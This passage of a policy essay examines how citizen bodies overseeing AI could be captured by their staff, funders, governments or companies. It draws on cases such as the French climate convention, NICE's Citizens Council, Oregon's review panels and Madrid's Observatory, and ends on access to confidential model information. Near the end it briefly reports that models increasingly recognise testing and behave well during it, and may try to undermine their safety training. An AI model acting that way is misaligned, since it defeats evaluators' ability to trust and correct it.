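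The Irish evidence is more direct. An expert advisory group prepared the Assembly's ballot papers, and members could ask for changes. Courant found no fault with this procedure on abortion or ageing, but found that on climate change the chair and the advisory group rejected most of the requested changes instead of letting the members decide. One member complained that the experts "have too much power on the ballot". Courant did not establish whether the amended ballot would have passed.

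In February 2021 the French members met again to judge the government's response. The same technical and legal advisers briefed them on how accurately the government had followed each measure. About 20 members gave measure after measure the lowest mark, whatever the advisers had reported. This was probably a protest against the government, and it suggests that the advisers' briefings did not persuade everyone.

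The French members also overruled their organisers several times. The governance committee had planned a group to discuss the carbon tax, which had helped set off the Yellow Vest protests. A few members angrily interrupted a session with economists, and the tax never returned to the agenda. Members later forced the committee to scrap a separate group on cross-cutting issues. They also voted against putting their technical proposals to a referendum, although prominent committee members had encouraged holding one.

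Giraudet and colleagues infer that the organisers framed the work heavily but left members free to choose. The evidence supports this for choices that members noticed. They could fight over the carbon tax because it was on the programme, but nobody seems to have fought over nuclear power. The carbon tax also shows that resisting the staff does not always serve the membership. At the first session, 72 of the 136 members surveyed had supported raising the tax, but a handful of loud people shut down the discussion.

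### What a standing panel learned, and what it didn't

Both assemblies were temporary, and permanence could make staff influence more or less of a problem. Permanent staff acquire habits, contacts and a reputation to protect, and new members see them as the people who know how things work. But permanence could also have helped the French members who disliked the block vote. They had no later ballot at which to demand another method, whereas in a permanent body they could have changed the rules for next time, or at least warned their successors.

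The NICE Citizens Council is a test case for these possibilities. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises on which treatments England's health service should provide. It created the Council to learn what the public thought about the values behind its decisions, such as whether a treatment for a young person is worth more than the same treatment for an old one. Atkinson and Sheard (2025) give the fullest account of the Council's rise and end in *NICE*, a history based on archives and 65 interviews.

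The Council had 30 members, with up to a third leaving at regular intervals. NICE considered drawing names from the electoral register but chose to advertise instead, so the Council wasn't a sortition body. A contractor, Vision 21, then picked applicants to match the population of England and Wales. NICE also paid Vision 21 to run the meetings, partly to keep members from repeating what NICE wanted to hear, which its planners called "contamination" or "capture".

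NICE kept control of the questions put to its Citizens Council, which it described as responding to "a question set by NICE". A workshop of insiders and outside stakeholders chose the early questions, and a subcommittee of NICE's board chose the later ones. The Council never ruled on individual drugs. According to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of* (2016), the Council met once a year for two days, in front of public observers, and NICE fed its conclusions into a general document on social value judgements.

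A team from the Open University followed the Council from 2002 to 2004, attending four meetings, interviewing members and working from video recordings. The project led to the book *Citizens at the Centre* (2006). On the second day of the Council's first meeting, members threw out the facilitators so that they could work out among themselves why they were there. NICE had asked them what it should take into account when deciding about "clinical need", and they found the question baffling. NICE's executives were delighted with the revolt and retold the story for years as proof that nobody had captured the Council.

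The members' rebellion against the facilitators was weak proof of independence, because they went on to answer NICE's question. The researchers counted contributions and found that the four members from ethnic minorities spoke significantly less than the average. In one session, most of the group clapped when a member accused minorities and disabled people of using their status when it suited them, and the facilitators put off any discussion of it. They failed to check this influence by the majority, which is one of the few effects in this literature measured directly from what people said in the sessions.

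Before the Council's fourth meeting, NICE drew lots to choose ten members to replace. It hoped to stop members from becoming "institutionalised" as they learned more about health debates, according to *Better by design?* (2006), a chapter by the same team. Rotation was thus a safeguard against capture, which is the best argument for it that its critics overlook. But rotation also removes members who have learned to argue with the experts. In one Council report, members recall that several of them had expressed doubts at earlier meetings about the quality-adjusted life year, NICE's basic unit of value, which weights a year of life by the patient's health. When NICE asked whether the measure needed changing, the Council recommended changes. A group that met only once would have found it harder to develop these doubts.

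The Council nevertheless had little influence. Tony Culyer, who served on NICE's board, told Atkinson and Sheard, "I don't think we ever changed very much, if anything". He valued the Council because it reassured the board when the two agreed, but he thought it very expensive. It cost just under £470,000 between 2002 and 2004. Critics had called it a fig leaf, and NICE's chair, Michael Rawlins, denied in The BMJ that its purpose was to deflect criticism. *Reframing citizen deliberation* (2006), the evaluators' study, reports that NICE found uses for the Council's first four reports, but that a reader hoping to find ordinary people's values set out and reconciled there "would emerge disappointed".

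NICE's Citizens Council stopped meeting without anyone abolishing it. Atkinson and Sheard date its last meeting to 2014, although NICE published a report of one held in 2015, and around 2019 the Council disappeared from NICE's website. Their interviewees disagreed about why it ended. One senior official thought there were only so many general questions to ask, while Culyer thought plenty remained. Key staff had also left, and citizens' juries had gone out of political fashion. Its successor, NICE Listens, uses outside contractors to run dialogues on ethical issues.

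NICE took great care over who ran the meetings, and nothing here suggests that its staff bullied members or doctored their reports. But NICE asked broad questions whose answers committed it to little, and it decided for itself what to do with those answers. An AI company, or a ministry that wanted to avoid controversy, could be happy with a citizen body on those terms. To prevent such an arrangement, members would need some control over the questions they are asked.

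### Why AI makes it harder

A climate assembly can call on university scientists who have no stake in any power station, but the people who know an unreleased AI model best work for the company building it. Many outside specialists have worked for such companies, hope to, or depend on them for access. Even honest witnesses with these ties may share assumptions, such as that the next model will be built and the only question is how. In Frazier's plan for a council that would choose model constitutions, government and industry experts would compile the training material. The government experts would not balance the industry experts on a question where both want the technology to advance quickly.

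The specialists in deliberation have ties to the companies too. Landemore (2026), in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, mentions having advised OpenAI on its 2023 programme for gathering public input. Landemore also describes a forum that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and an exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up principles with about 1,000 Americans. The companies deserve some credit for these efforts, but many of the best-qualified designers a new citizen body could recruit would already have worked with the firms it oversees.

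The UK's People's Panel on AI shows how a body can depend on someone else's programme. In November 2023, 12 people recruited at random by the Sortition Foundation were to watch and discuss the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data organised the Panel and HVM facilitated it. HVM's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) announced the Panel and promised that members would engage "meaningfully and with confidence". The notice predates the events, so it describes the plan but cannot show how the organisers affected the verdict. Under that plan, the members' main evidence would come from events arranged for other audiences, and Connected by Data's choice of key events would matter a great deal.

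Staff in any large consultation have to condense far more text than members can read. The French Convention received about 3,400 public contributions and left them largely unused, mainly because members already had too much to absorb. A language model could have summarised them in an afternoon, and a secretariat in 2026 would be strongly tempted to use one. The model could also condense testimony, draft questions for witnesses and propose wording that most members might accept. Human staff can steer the process through each of these tasks.

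Landemore, who also observed the French Convention, warns that such models are not neutral. The evidence comes from The Economist, which compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with those of people in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. The models also tended to compress differences between moral views. A summary written by such a model might omit religious objections to AI or merge several distinct complaints into one.

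That last step is an inference, because how a model answers a values questionnaire may not predict how faithfully it summarises someone else's argument. A body overseeing AI has a further problem, because the testimony being summarised may be about the company that made the model. This is a problem even if the company has not rigged the model, since members would have no easy way of knowing. Landemore suggests having several models debate, which would leave a record of their disagreements for people to inspect, but admits that a few labs would still control them all. Running an open-weight model on the secretariat's own computers would stop the maker from altering it later, but would not remove the values it acquired in training.

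A secretariat could take simpler precautions. It could bar any model from summarising evidence about its own maker, and keep human note-takers at the tables, as the Irish assemblies do. Staff could also summarise a random sample of submissions by hand and show members where their summaries differ from the model's. These measures would slow a body that critics already consider too slow.

### Testing the safeguards

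Giving members control over the process seems the natural way to limit this influence, and Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council already has much of that control. The French experience shows that a right to request witnesses achieves little by itself, since organisers can let requests lapse. A stronger rule would reserve, say, a third of the speaking time for witnesses the members name, and require the secretariat to explain in writing any failure to secure them. But new members can't request witnesses they have never heard of, and may fall back on famous ones. Ostbelgien reduces this problem by drawing its Council from former participants.

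Members should also be able to dismiss a facilitator. NICE's Council dismissed one without any formal right to do so, although its meetings were open to observers and its host enjoyed the story. The carbon tax episode suggests that a confident minority could use this power against a facilitator who is trying to let quieter people speak. A high threshold would help. Vandamme notes that members of the Brussels parliament's mixed committees can recall their own rapporteurs, but only with 90 per cent approval. That seems too high for removing paid staff, and two thirds in a secret ballot might be enough.

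Opposing sides can also choose the evidence. Each side names its own witnesses and questions the other's, so experts face the questioning that the French experts never did. NICE similarly invited thinkers with opposing views when its Council considered age. The health economist Alan Williams argued that fairness over a lifetime required discriminating against the old, and later estimated that he had convinced only about a third of the members. Members can more easily reject an expert who openly takes a side and faces an opponent than a briefing that sounds neutral.

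With this approach, it is hard to decide who the sides are. On AI they might include the developers, researchers who fear a catastrophe, campaigners against present harms such as biased hiring software, and people who think the whole subject is oversold. Members rarely notice decisions such as leaving one of these groups out. The developers can also afford better advocates than anyone else. Even simple rules on access need policing. A member of the Irish Convention told Courant that senators with an interest in keeping their chamber left printed material on every table, bypassing the process for submissions.

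Vandamme argues that organisers should perhaps be more accountable than an assembly's members, because they make most of the design choices and are usually the ones who claim that the assembly represents the public. They should justify those choices publicly before the first meeting, in time for people to object. For a permanent system, Vandamme wants a clear chain of accountability, perhaps through a steering committee that includes members of parliamentary parties or people answerable to parliament. On this view, Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council isn't enough, because the process cannot be entirely self-regulated.

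Ireland shows how difficult it is to decide how independent of government an assembly's organisers should be. The prime minister appoints the assembly's chair and secretary, although OECD guidance recommends an arm's-length team separate from the authority that commissions the process. Civil servants told Saintraint and Jane Suiter that the state already trusts them to run core public institutions, and that outsourcing would stop the state building its own skills. Their argument has some support, since Saintraint credits successive chairs and secretaries with winning payment for members and a more robust lottery. In *Reflections from the Chair*, an account of chairing the assembly on biodiversity, Ni Shuilleabhain (2026) maintains that the commissioning body steps back and no government department influences the deliberations. However, the prime minister had nominated Ni Shuilleabhain as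 chair, and the government had specified the assembly's topic.

The value of a separate board depends on how its members behave. The French Convention had three guarantors to protect its impartiality, and they reported after every session. Yet the observers saw one of them give members a personal opinion on some of the measures. Vandamme also mentions a design in which a second body chosen by lottery checks that the first one follows its rules. That body would need its own staff, and someone would have to watch them. Checking whether the secretariat followed a published procedure takes much less expertise than preparing a hearing on AI, so this regress is less worrying than it sounds. But such a check would not detect that a question was too narrow if the procedure was fair.

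Publishing everything would let outsiders catch some of what a board misses. Ireland live-streams its assemblies' sessions, and NICE posted the Council's reports online. The French organisers, however, closed the group deliberations and the drafting from the sixth session onwards to keep outside pressure off the text. This kept lobbyists out, but it also hid the lawyers and advisers when they had the most influence. A body could keep its drafting private until the vote and then release every version, marked to show who proposed each change. An AI overseer would have to keep some material secret for much longer.

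Someone also needs to study the published records. The Open University team discovered the imbalance in speaking time because it had video, transcripts and two years to study them. The French observers had similar access but promised not to release preliminary results while the Convention was sitting, so their findings came too late for its members. NICE asked its evaluators for substantial feedback between the second and third meetings and changed the meetings partly in response. A permanent body could do the same every year, provided that its secretariat did not choose the evaluators.

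## Dependence on funders and the risk of abolition

Funders can weaken a citizen body by paying for only some topics or letting a grant lapse, a government can close it, and companies can lobby individual members or offer them money. These pressures need different safeguards, and protecting against one can worsen another. For instance, a body that refuses company money may end up depending on a single ministry.

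### Who pays, and for which questions

The worry about funders assumes that a citizen body cannot earn its own income, that its funders care what it concludes, and that its staff know roughly what those funders want to hear. If all three are true, staff who need a grant renewed will drift towards topics that cause no trouble, without funders having to give an order.

Hennig (2024) supports the assumption that funders care what an assembly concludes, arguing in *The advantages and perils of a civil-society-led European Citizens' Assembly* that no campaign group would call for one unless it expected the outcome to help its cause. For example, three British conservation charities organised the People's Plan for Nature and then used it to promote their climate policies. A sponsor can bias the results without interfering in any session if it pays for assemblies on subjects where polls already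 favour its cause. Hennig, whose Sortition Foundation runs lotteries for such assemblies, wants the organisers to be independent of the sponsor. This would protect the sessions from interference, but the sponsor would still decide whether an assembly is held.

AI companies have had that choice in every exercise they have funded. OpenAI's 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test their methods, but Landemore writes that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. Anthropic trained a model on the principles from its own public exercise and found it less biased in some areas than a model trained on principles the company had written. Yet a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and from the model. Meta has held several large public forums, two of them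 on generative AI, but has not turned them into a standing institution.

This shows that the company alone decides whether to consult citizens again, and that a good result does not guarantee a second round. It does not show that a company buried an answer it disliked. Leaving this decision to the company is tolerable in an experiment, but not when citizens are meant to oversee the company.

Meta gave up more control when it created its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the Board, and it added $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the trust does not oblige it to add more when the money runs out or to consult the Board on important changes. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced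 the end of its American fact-checking programme without first asking the Board for an opinion. Frazier also criticises the Board for lacking the capacity to handle all the appeals it receives and for choosing cases that are in the news.

### Oregon's panels: a law without a budget

Oregon tried to keep interested donors out by law. Since 2011 it has had a permanent system for reviewing laws that citizens propose for a statewide vote. A panel of 18 to 24 voters, chosen by lot to resemble the electorate, spends several days questioning supporters and opponents of a measure. It then writes a short statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters. A commission of 11 people, six of them former panellists, picks the measures and oversees the reviews.

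Under the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum*, the commission may not take money from political committees, company treasuries or union treasuries, or from any source that might pass such money on. If anyone gives more than $100 in a year, the commission must publish the donor's name and address and the amount within 14 days. An AI body would need to extend the ban to individuals, since an executive with a fortune in company shares could still donate personally.

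The legislators provided no money themselves. Four months before each general election, the commission must determine whether it can afford its duties, and if it can't, the law forbids it to hold any reviews that year. The Oregon Legislative Fiscal Office's *Citizens Initiative Review Commission* (2013) reports that the legislature had set the commission's spending limit at one dollar, so in September 2012 the commission had to ask for permission to spend its donations. It had no staff posts. A non-profit, Healthy Democracy Oregon, raised the money and was also the main contractor running the reviews. The Fiscal Office recommended abolishing the commission as a separate agency, reasoning that advocates of the reviews would probably continue the work anyway.

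The commission, not its donors, chose which measures to review, although the law told it to take the available funds into account. Lack of money also affected the reviews themselves. A fact sheet on the Oregon Legislature's website, compiled by a student working with Healthy Democracy in 2017, reports that organisers cut the reviews from five days to four and the panels from 24 people to about 20. This saved money, though some panellists had also found the process too long. The fact sheet calls private donations "an increasingly uncertain source of funding". Healthy Democracy had an interest in saying so, but the Fiscal Office had already described the same dependence while arguing for abolition. The sums were small. The Citizens' Initiative Review Commission's *Commission Budget* shows planned spending of $243,250 for the two years to June 2019.

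A bill in the Oregon Legislature (2019) would have created an endowment for the commission and paid for reviews from the interest. Neither that bill nor a 2023 bill to abolish the commission became law.

In 2026 money hardly mattered, because no citizen-proposed measure was heading for the ballot in Oregon. News From The States' *Are we letting Oregon's initiative process become playground political weirdness* traces the decline in such measures from an average of ten per general election in the 1990s and 2000s to about two so far this decade. A citizen body whose only job depends on another process can become idle when that process is no longer used. An AI body that only reviewed applications for a particular licence would run the same risk if a government stopped requiring the licence.

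### What a new government can undo

Abolition requires a government with a motive to close the body, the legal power to do it, and little to lose politically. Madrid met all three conditions within a year.

On 29 January 2019 the city council turned an old committee of officials, the Observatorio de la Ciudad, into a permanent assembly of 49 residents chosen by lot for one year. Ganuza and Menéndez-Blanco (2020), in *Did you win?*, report that the city wrote to 30,000 households and that 1,135 people accepted. The members could examine any city policy and call for a public vote on the most popular proposal on the city's online platform.

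The founders knew that other parties would object, so they placed the Observatory in the highest category of municipal law, but only the governing party and its Socialist allies voted for it, according to Participedia's *El Observatorio de la Ciudad (The City Observatory)* (2020). Opponents complained that it duplicated the council's own functions. Open Government Partnership's *Madrid Design Report 2018 2020* (2021) praised the Observatory as innovative, but listed a change of government at the May 2019 elections among the main challenges facing the city's open government plan.

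The right won those elections. The Observatory kept meeting, and at its third session, on 26 October, members agreed to examine transport, cleaning, inequality between districts and innovation. They also discussed a proposal to fine people who don't clean up after their dogs. On 11 November the city opened a two-week public consultation on abolishing the Observatory. Members met once more, on 30 November, and the full council repealed the regulation on 25 February 2020.

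Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *Memoria de análisis de impacto normativo de la derogación del Reglamento Orgánico* (2019), the city's official justification, argued that the Observatory's proper function was to tell residents how well the city was run. It also objected that the four sessions had cost €144,259, and argued that abolition would free resources for all the people of Madrid, "not 49 people". But more than half of that money went on the first session, including €42,350 for the venue. The later sessions cost between €21,000 and €25,000 each, so a normal year of eight would have cost less than €200,000. A city with a budget of several billion euros did not need to close the Observatory to save that much.

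The motive was more likely political, and the Observatory's powers may have strengthened it. Ganuza and Menéndez-Blanco note that most handbooks advise against letting a lottery-selected body set its own agenda. Seubert, in *Empowering European Citizens but Avoiding Illusionary Promises!*, warns that such bodies may become rivals to parliaments, but also that a body too closely tied to the authorities may only lend them legitimacy. Companies and ministers would both have reasons to want an AI body abolished if it were strong enough to delay a release.

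Madrid's legal precaution made little difference, since a new majority could repeal what the old one had passed. The parliament in Ostbelgien founded its own permanent body at almost the same time (ConstitutionNet, *Institutionalizing deliberative mini-publics in Madrid City and German Speaking Belgium*, 2019). That vote was unanimous, and the body is still running. Cross-party support probably mattered more than the rank of the law. But the Ostbelgien body was also weaker than Madrid's, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to its survival.

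Congress created the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. It was an expert office, not a citizen body, and its bipartisan design did not save it, even though its governing board of legislators was split equally between the two parties. After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, they looked for cuts to Congress's own spending. The office cost about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995 after Congress stopped funding it, although the law that created it was never repealed. Some Republicans also thought that its reports leaned towards the Democrats, and supporters have argued ever since about how much this mattered.

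Legislators can slow abolition, for instance by requiring a year's notice and a public hearing with the members. A later majority could repeal the notice rule, but it would have to do so openly. In Madrid, such a rule might have given the members time to finish examining the policies they had just chosen.

### Degrees of protection

Statutory funding means money guaranteed by law, but protection varies in strength, and its two weakest forms don't really guarantee any money.

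| Degree | Example | What it prevents | What can still happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal existence without money | Oregon's commission; the Office of Technology Assessment since 1995 | Abolition without a vote | The body has no money to work |
| Yearly public budget | Ostbelgien | Dependence on private donors | A cut after an unwelcome report |
| Guarantee for several years | The BBC's licence fee | Punishment during the guaranteed period | Hard bargaining at renewal |
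| Separate source, such as a levy or endowment | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; Meta's Oversight Board | Closure because nobody renews the budget | A change in the law, or leaders who decline the money |

A multi-year funding guarantee moves the pressure to the renewal date. The British government sets the BBC's licence fee for several years at a time, and in 2015 it used the negotiations to make the BBC take on the cost of free licences for people over 75. An AI body with a five-year budget could criticise a government freely in the second year but might hold back in the fifth. Fixing the renewal date well away from elections and negotiations over AI laws would help a little.

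Opponents can close a body that depends on a yearly budget by blocking a vote, but if a levy or an endowment funds it, they have to win a vote to end the funding.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects Americans in their dealings with lenders, is a hard test of this idea. Congress designed it in 2010 so that its funding would not depend on yearly budgets. The director asks the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for whatever the Bureau reasonably needs, up to a legal limit. Lenders argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution, but the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in 2024.

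The Bureau nevertheless lost its independence in 2025. In February, the acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work and informed the Federal Reserve that the Bureau did not need its next payment. He then tried to dismiss most of the staff, which led to a long court battle. In July, Congress cut the Bureau's funding cap by almost half. In November, government lawyers argued that the Federal Reserve, which had been running at a loss, had no earnings from which it could legally pay the Bureau. A federal judge rejected this argument at the end of December, and the Bureau asked for money again in January 2026.

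The separate funding source kept the Bureau alive, because opponents had to defend their actions in court and could not just let a budget expire. But while its designers had protected it from hostile legislators, they left the request for money to a director whom the president could dismiss. A citizen body should therefore receive its money automatically on a fixed date, without anyone having to request it. The law could also require the secretariat to spend enough to hold a minimum number of sessions, and let members sue if it does not.

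### Can a government dismiss the members?

American law has become less favourable to independent bodies. In Trump v. Slaughter, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Its commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and the law had allowed presidents to dismiss them only for specific failings. A president can now replace them all at once despite the staggered terms.

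The Supreme Court protected a Federal Reserve governor from dismissal, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A new AI body would be unwise to count on similar treatment, since it would have no comparable history.

The ruling applies to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026), so its effect on a purely advisory body is less clear. Frazier's Council would set conditions for federal contracts, which a court might well regard as executive power. A federal citizen body may therefore have to choose between binding authority and members whom the president cannot dismiss. Congress could place the body within the legislative branch, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment, but the body could then only advise, and Congress would control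 its budget. States have more freedom, because the ruling interprets the federal constitution's separation of powers.

Sortition offers some protection because a president who dismisses a member chosen by lottery cannot pick a friendlier replacement, as he could after dismissing a commissioner. Dismissals would still weaken the body if nobody held the next draw, or if it could not meet with empty seats. The law should therefore require a new draw within a set number of weeks and let the remaining members keep meeting until then.

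### Making the developers pay

A levy on frontier developers would give the oversight body a separate source of funding. The companies it oversees would be paying for it, but the risk of capture comes mainly from a company's freedom to stop paying, which a levy would remove. For this reason, Britain stopped letting gambling companies decide how much to give to research on gambling harm and treatment for it, after some gave very little. Since April 2025 they have had to pay a levy of between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of the money they keep after paying out winnings.

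A levy on developers' revenue to fund a citizen body could be set at a very low rate. Hennig guesses that a European panel of 150 people, meeting for two weekends in person and one online, costs about €2 million, much of it for translation and travel. Five such panels a year would cost €10 million. If the developers' combined revenue were €100 billion, a levy of 0.01 per cent would cover it.

Companies that must pay can still gain influence by helping to set the terms. American drug companies pay fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance targets with the industry. Critics say this makes the agency too concerned with speed. A levy on AI developers with no expiry date would give them fewer occasions to bargain.

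Companies may also be able to choose their overseer. American banks could once choose between federal supervisors that were funded by fees from the banks they supervised. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. A levy based on where a developer has its headquarters would create the same incentive, so the levy should depend on sales in the country instead.

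The small number of payers is a harder problem. Only a few companies train frontier models, so one of them might supply a third of the money. If the levy were a percentage of revenue, a citizen body would cut its own income by recommending that a company pause a product. Legislators could avoid this by fixing the total in law, raising it with inflation and dividing it among the developers according to revenue. If one company earned less, the others would pay more. The treasury could collect the money and make up any shortfall, so staff would never need to know who had paid.

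### Lobbying the members

Rotation might protect members from lobbyists. Kalypso Nicolaidis proposes a permanent European assembly that would replace its members every six months, and argues that "special interests, lobbies and factions do not have enough time to capture them". Seubert, who quotes this claim, doubts that ordinary citizens could keep powerful interests in check and thinks professional politicians have an advantage. Neither offers evidence, and they seem to have different kinds of influence in mind.

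Nicolaidis is right about influence that depends on long acquaintance. Well-connected lobbyists in American state legislatures lost business when turnover was high, and if a lobbyist took a year to befriend a member of a six-month assembly, the assembly would already have ended. Members chosen by lottery are also harder to reward than politicians because they have no campaigns or party careers.

Seubert's doubts apply better to persuasion and bribery. An experienced politician has heard many companies promise jobs and warn of foreign competition, and usually has advisers who can check these claims, while a new member lacks both the experience and the advisers. A bribe could also tempt a lottery member more, because a company could offer many times the modest meeting fee, or a job after the term ends, and the member has no political reputation to lose. Reports of bribery in citizens' assemblies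 are hard to find, but this is weak reassurance because most assemblies only advise, so companies have had little reason to bribe their members.

Voting rules affect how many members a company would have to bribe. Madrid's Observatory needed the votes of 80 per cent of its members, or 40 of 49, to pass its own proposals, so a company could block one by bribing ten members. Under a simple majority, it would need 25. Designers adopt high thresholds to encourage consensus, but they also make it easier for a company to prevent action, which is usually what a company facing an overseer wants. A simple majority would be safer for decisions to investigate a company or demand an explanation.

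Ordinary precautions would cover much of the remaining risk. Members could declare gifts and approaches, and the law could treat bribing them like bribing a judge. Developers could be barred from hiring members for two years after they leave. The body could keep members' names private until the first session. Drawing a jury from a larger pool just before each decision would leave little time to find the jurors. These measures would not stop a company from advertising to the public, including members.

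The AI industry's political spending has mostly gone into elections so far. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, about 400 times what Oregon's commission planned to spend in two years. AI companies don't all want the same policies, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. This money can help elect the legislators who decide whether an oversight body keeps its budget and powers, even though it could not buy a seat in a body chosen by lot.

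## Lay members' access to confidential model information

A company can frustrate an overseer without lobbying or bribing anyone, simply by keeping the important documents to itself. Sometimes it has good reasons to, and critics think those reasons are especially strong when the overseers are strangers picked by lottery. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Overseeing AI development requires confidential model information.
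2. Companies and governments can safely share this information only with people whom someone has vetted and bound to secrecy.
3. Vetting would spoil a random sample, because some of the people drawn would fail and others would refuse.
4. Members must therefore rely on summaries by people who have seen the originals.

Ministers and judges routinely rely on summaries, but they can usually ask to see the original. Lay members who can't would have no way to discover that a summary was slanted, which would make their dependence on staff much worse.

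### What companies keep secret, and why

A model's weights are the most valuable secret, because anyone who copies them has the model. Companies also protect their training methods, security measures, results of tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reports, and records of how they use their models internally.

The dispute over lay members' access is about confidential material other than the model's weights. Citizens have no use for the weights, because nobody can judge a model by reading billions of numbers, and every extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers whose applications it had approved, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

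Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information from the public: malicious actors could use some of it, and some of it is commercially sensitive. Governments also cite national security, and each of these three reasons calls for a different remedy.

| Reason for secrecy | Whom a leak harms | Typical material | Most useful remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
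| Trade secrets | The company | Training methods, computing power | Confidentiality agreements, limits on working for rivals, publication after a delay |
| Information hazards | The public | Prompts that draw out dangerous abilities, unfixed security flaws | Removing the dangerous detail before members see the rest |
| National security | The state and its citizens | Classified tests, intelligence about attackers | Clearance or supervised viewing, and someone who can challenge the classification |

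The threat of a lawsuit protects trade secrets tolerably well, because the harm from a leak is mostly financial and the secrets lose value as methods change. It works badly for information hazards, such as instructions for making a dangerous virus, because a court can't undo the harm of publishing them and the person who leaked them probably couldn't pay damages. But members seldom need such instructions. They can decide, without learning how a virus is made, whether a company should release a model that helps beginners make it.

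Commercial and safety reasons for withholding information can overlap. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed much of the evidence and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts protect Anthropic's lead, but anyone worried about a race between developers might also want them.

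Companies may withhold information because it is embarrassing, which is a bad reason, and claim a better one. OpenAI's agreement with the evaluator Apollo Research is meant to prevent this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

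### How much each job requires

Citizen overseers need the least confidential information when they set general limits on risk. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a panel of residents to consider whether Harvard and MIT could carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. None of the residents specialized in the field. They heard evidence for several months and recommended that the work go ahead with stricter safeguards than the national guidelines required. The precedent is only partial, because the city handpicked the panel and the universities had few secrets to protect, but a citizen body deciding how much risk from AI is acceptable would face a similar question.

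Some limits on AI are secret, however. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities and setting the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Citizens could propose their own threshold, but they couldn't compare it with the government's.

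Checking whether a company has passed a limit requires more information. In August 2026 Anthropic stated in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where its central estimate was just below double and it said that more than double seemed plausible. METR read both versions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A citizen panel with only the public version would probably have concluded that the threshold was still some way off.

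Public evidence can sometimes be enough to judge a developer's risk claims. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. Among other faults, the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any major field. The private material was most useful for showing that the company's reasoning was weak.

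Judging a particular release is the most demanding job, and it is getting harder because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave well during the test. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* that evaluators who spoke to TechCrunch therefore want to examine saved versions of a model from throughout training, along with the training environments and logs. A research head at Apollo wants to be able to check whether a model ever tried to undermine its own safety training. The logs would be far too long and technical for citizens to read themselves, so they would need an answer from someone who had read them and some reason to trust that person.

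Oversight therefore needs confidential information when it covers releases, only partly needs it for reviews of conduct, and mostly does not need it for general limits. Even for releases, someone on the public's side must see the material, but not every member has to.

### Who sees the material now

Government institutes get early access mostly by agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, and its staff go through government security checks. CAISI, its American counterpart, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 covering models before and after release. The detailed terms are largely private.

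The American executive order added a voluntary framework under which a company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists the conditions, which include intellectual property protections, nondisclosure rules and safeguards against leaks by insiders. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by their August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was still unpublished in mid-October. A citizen body could in theory be a trusted partner, but outsiders cannot tell whether the framework would allow it.

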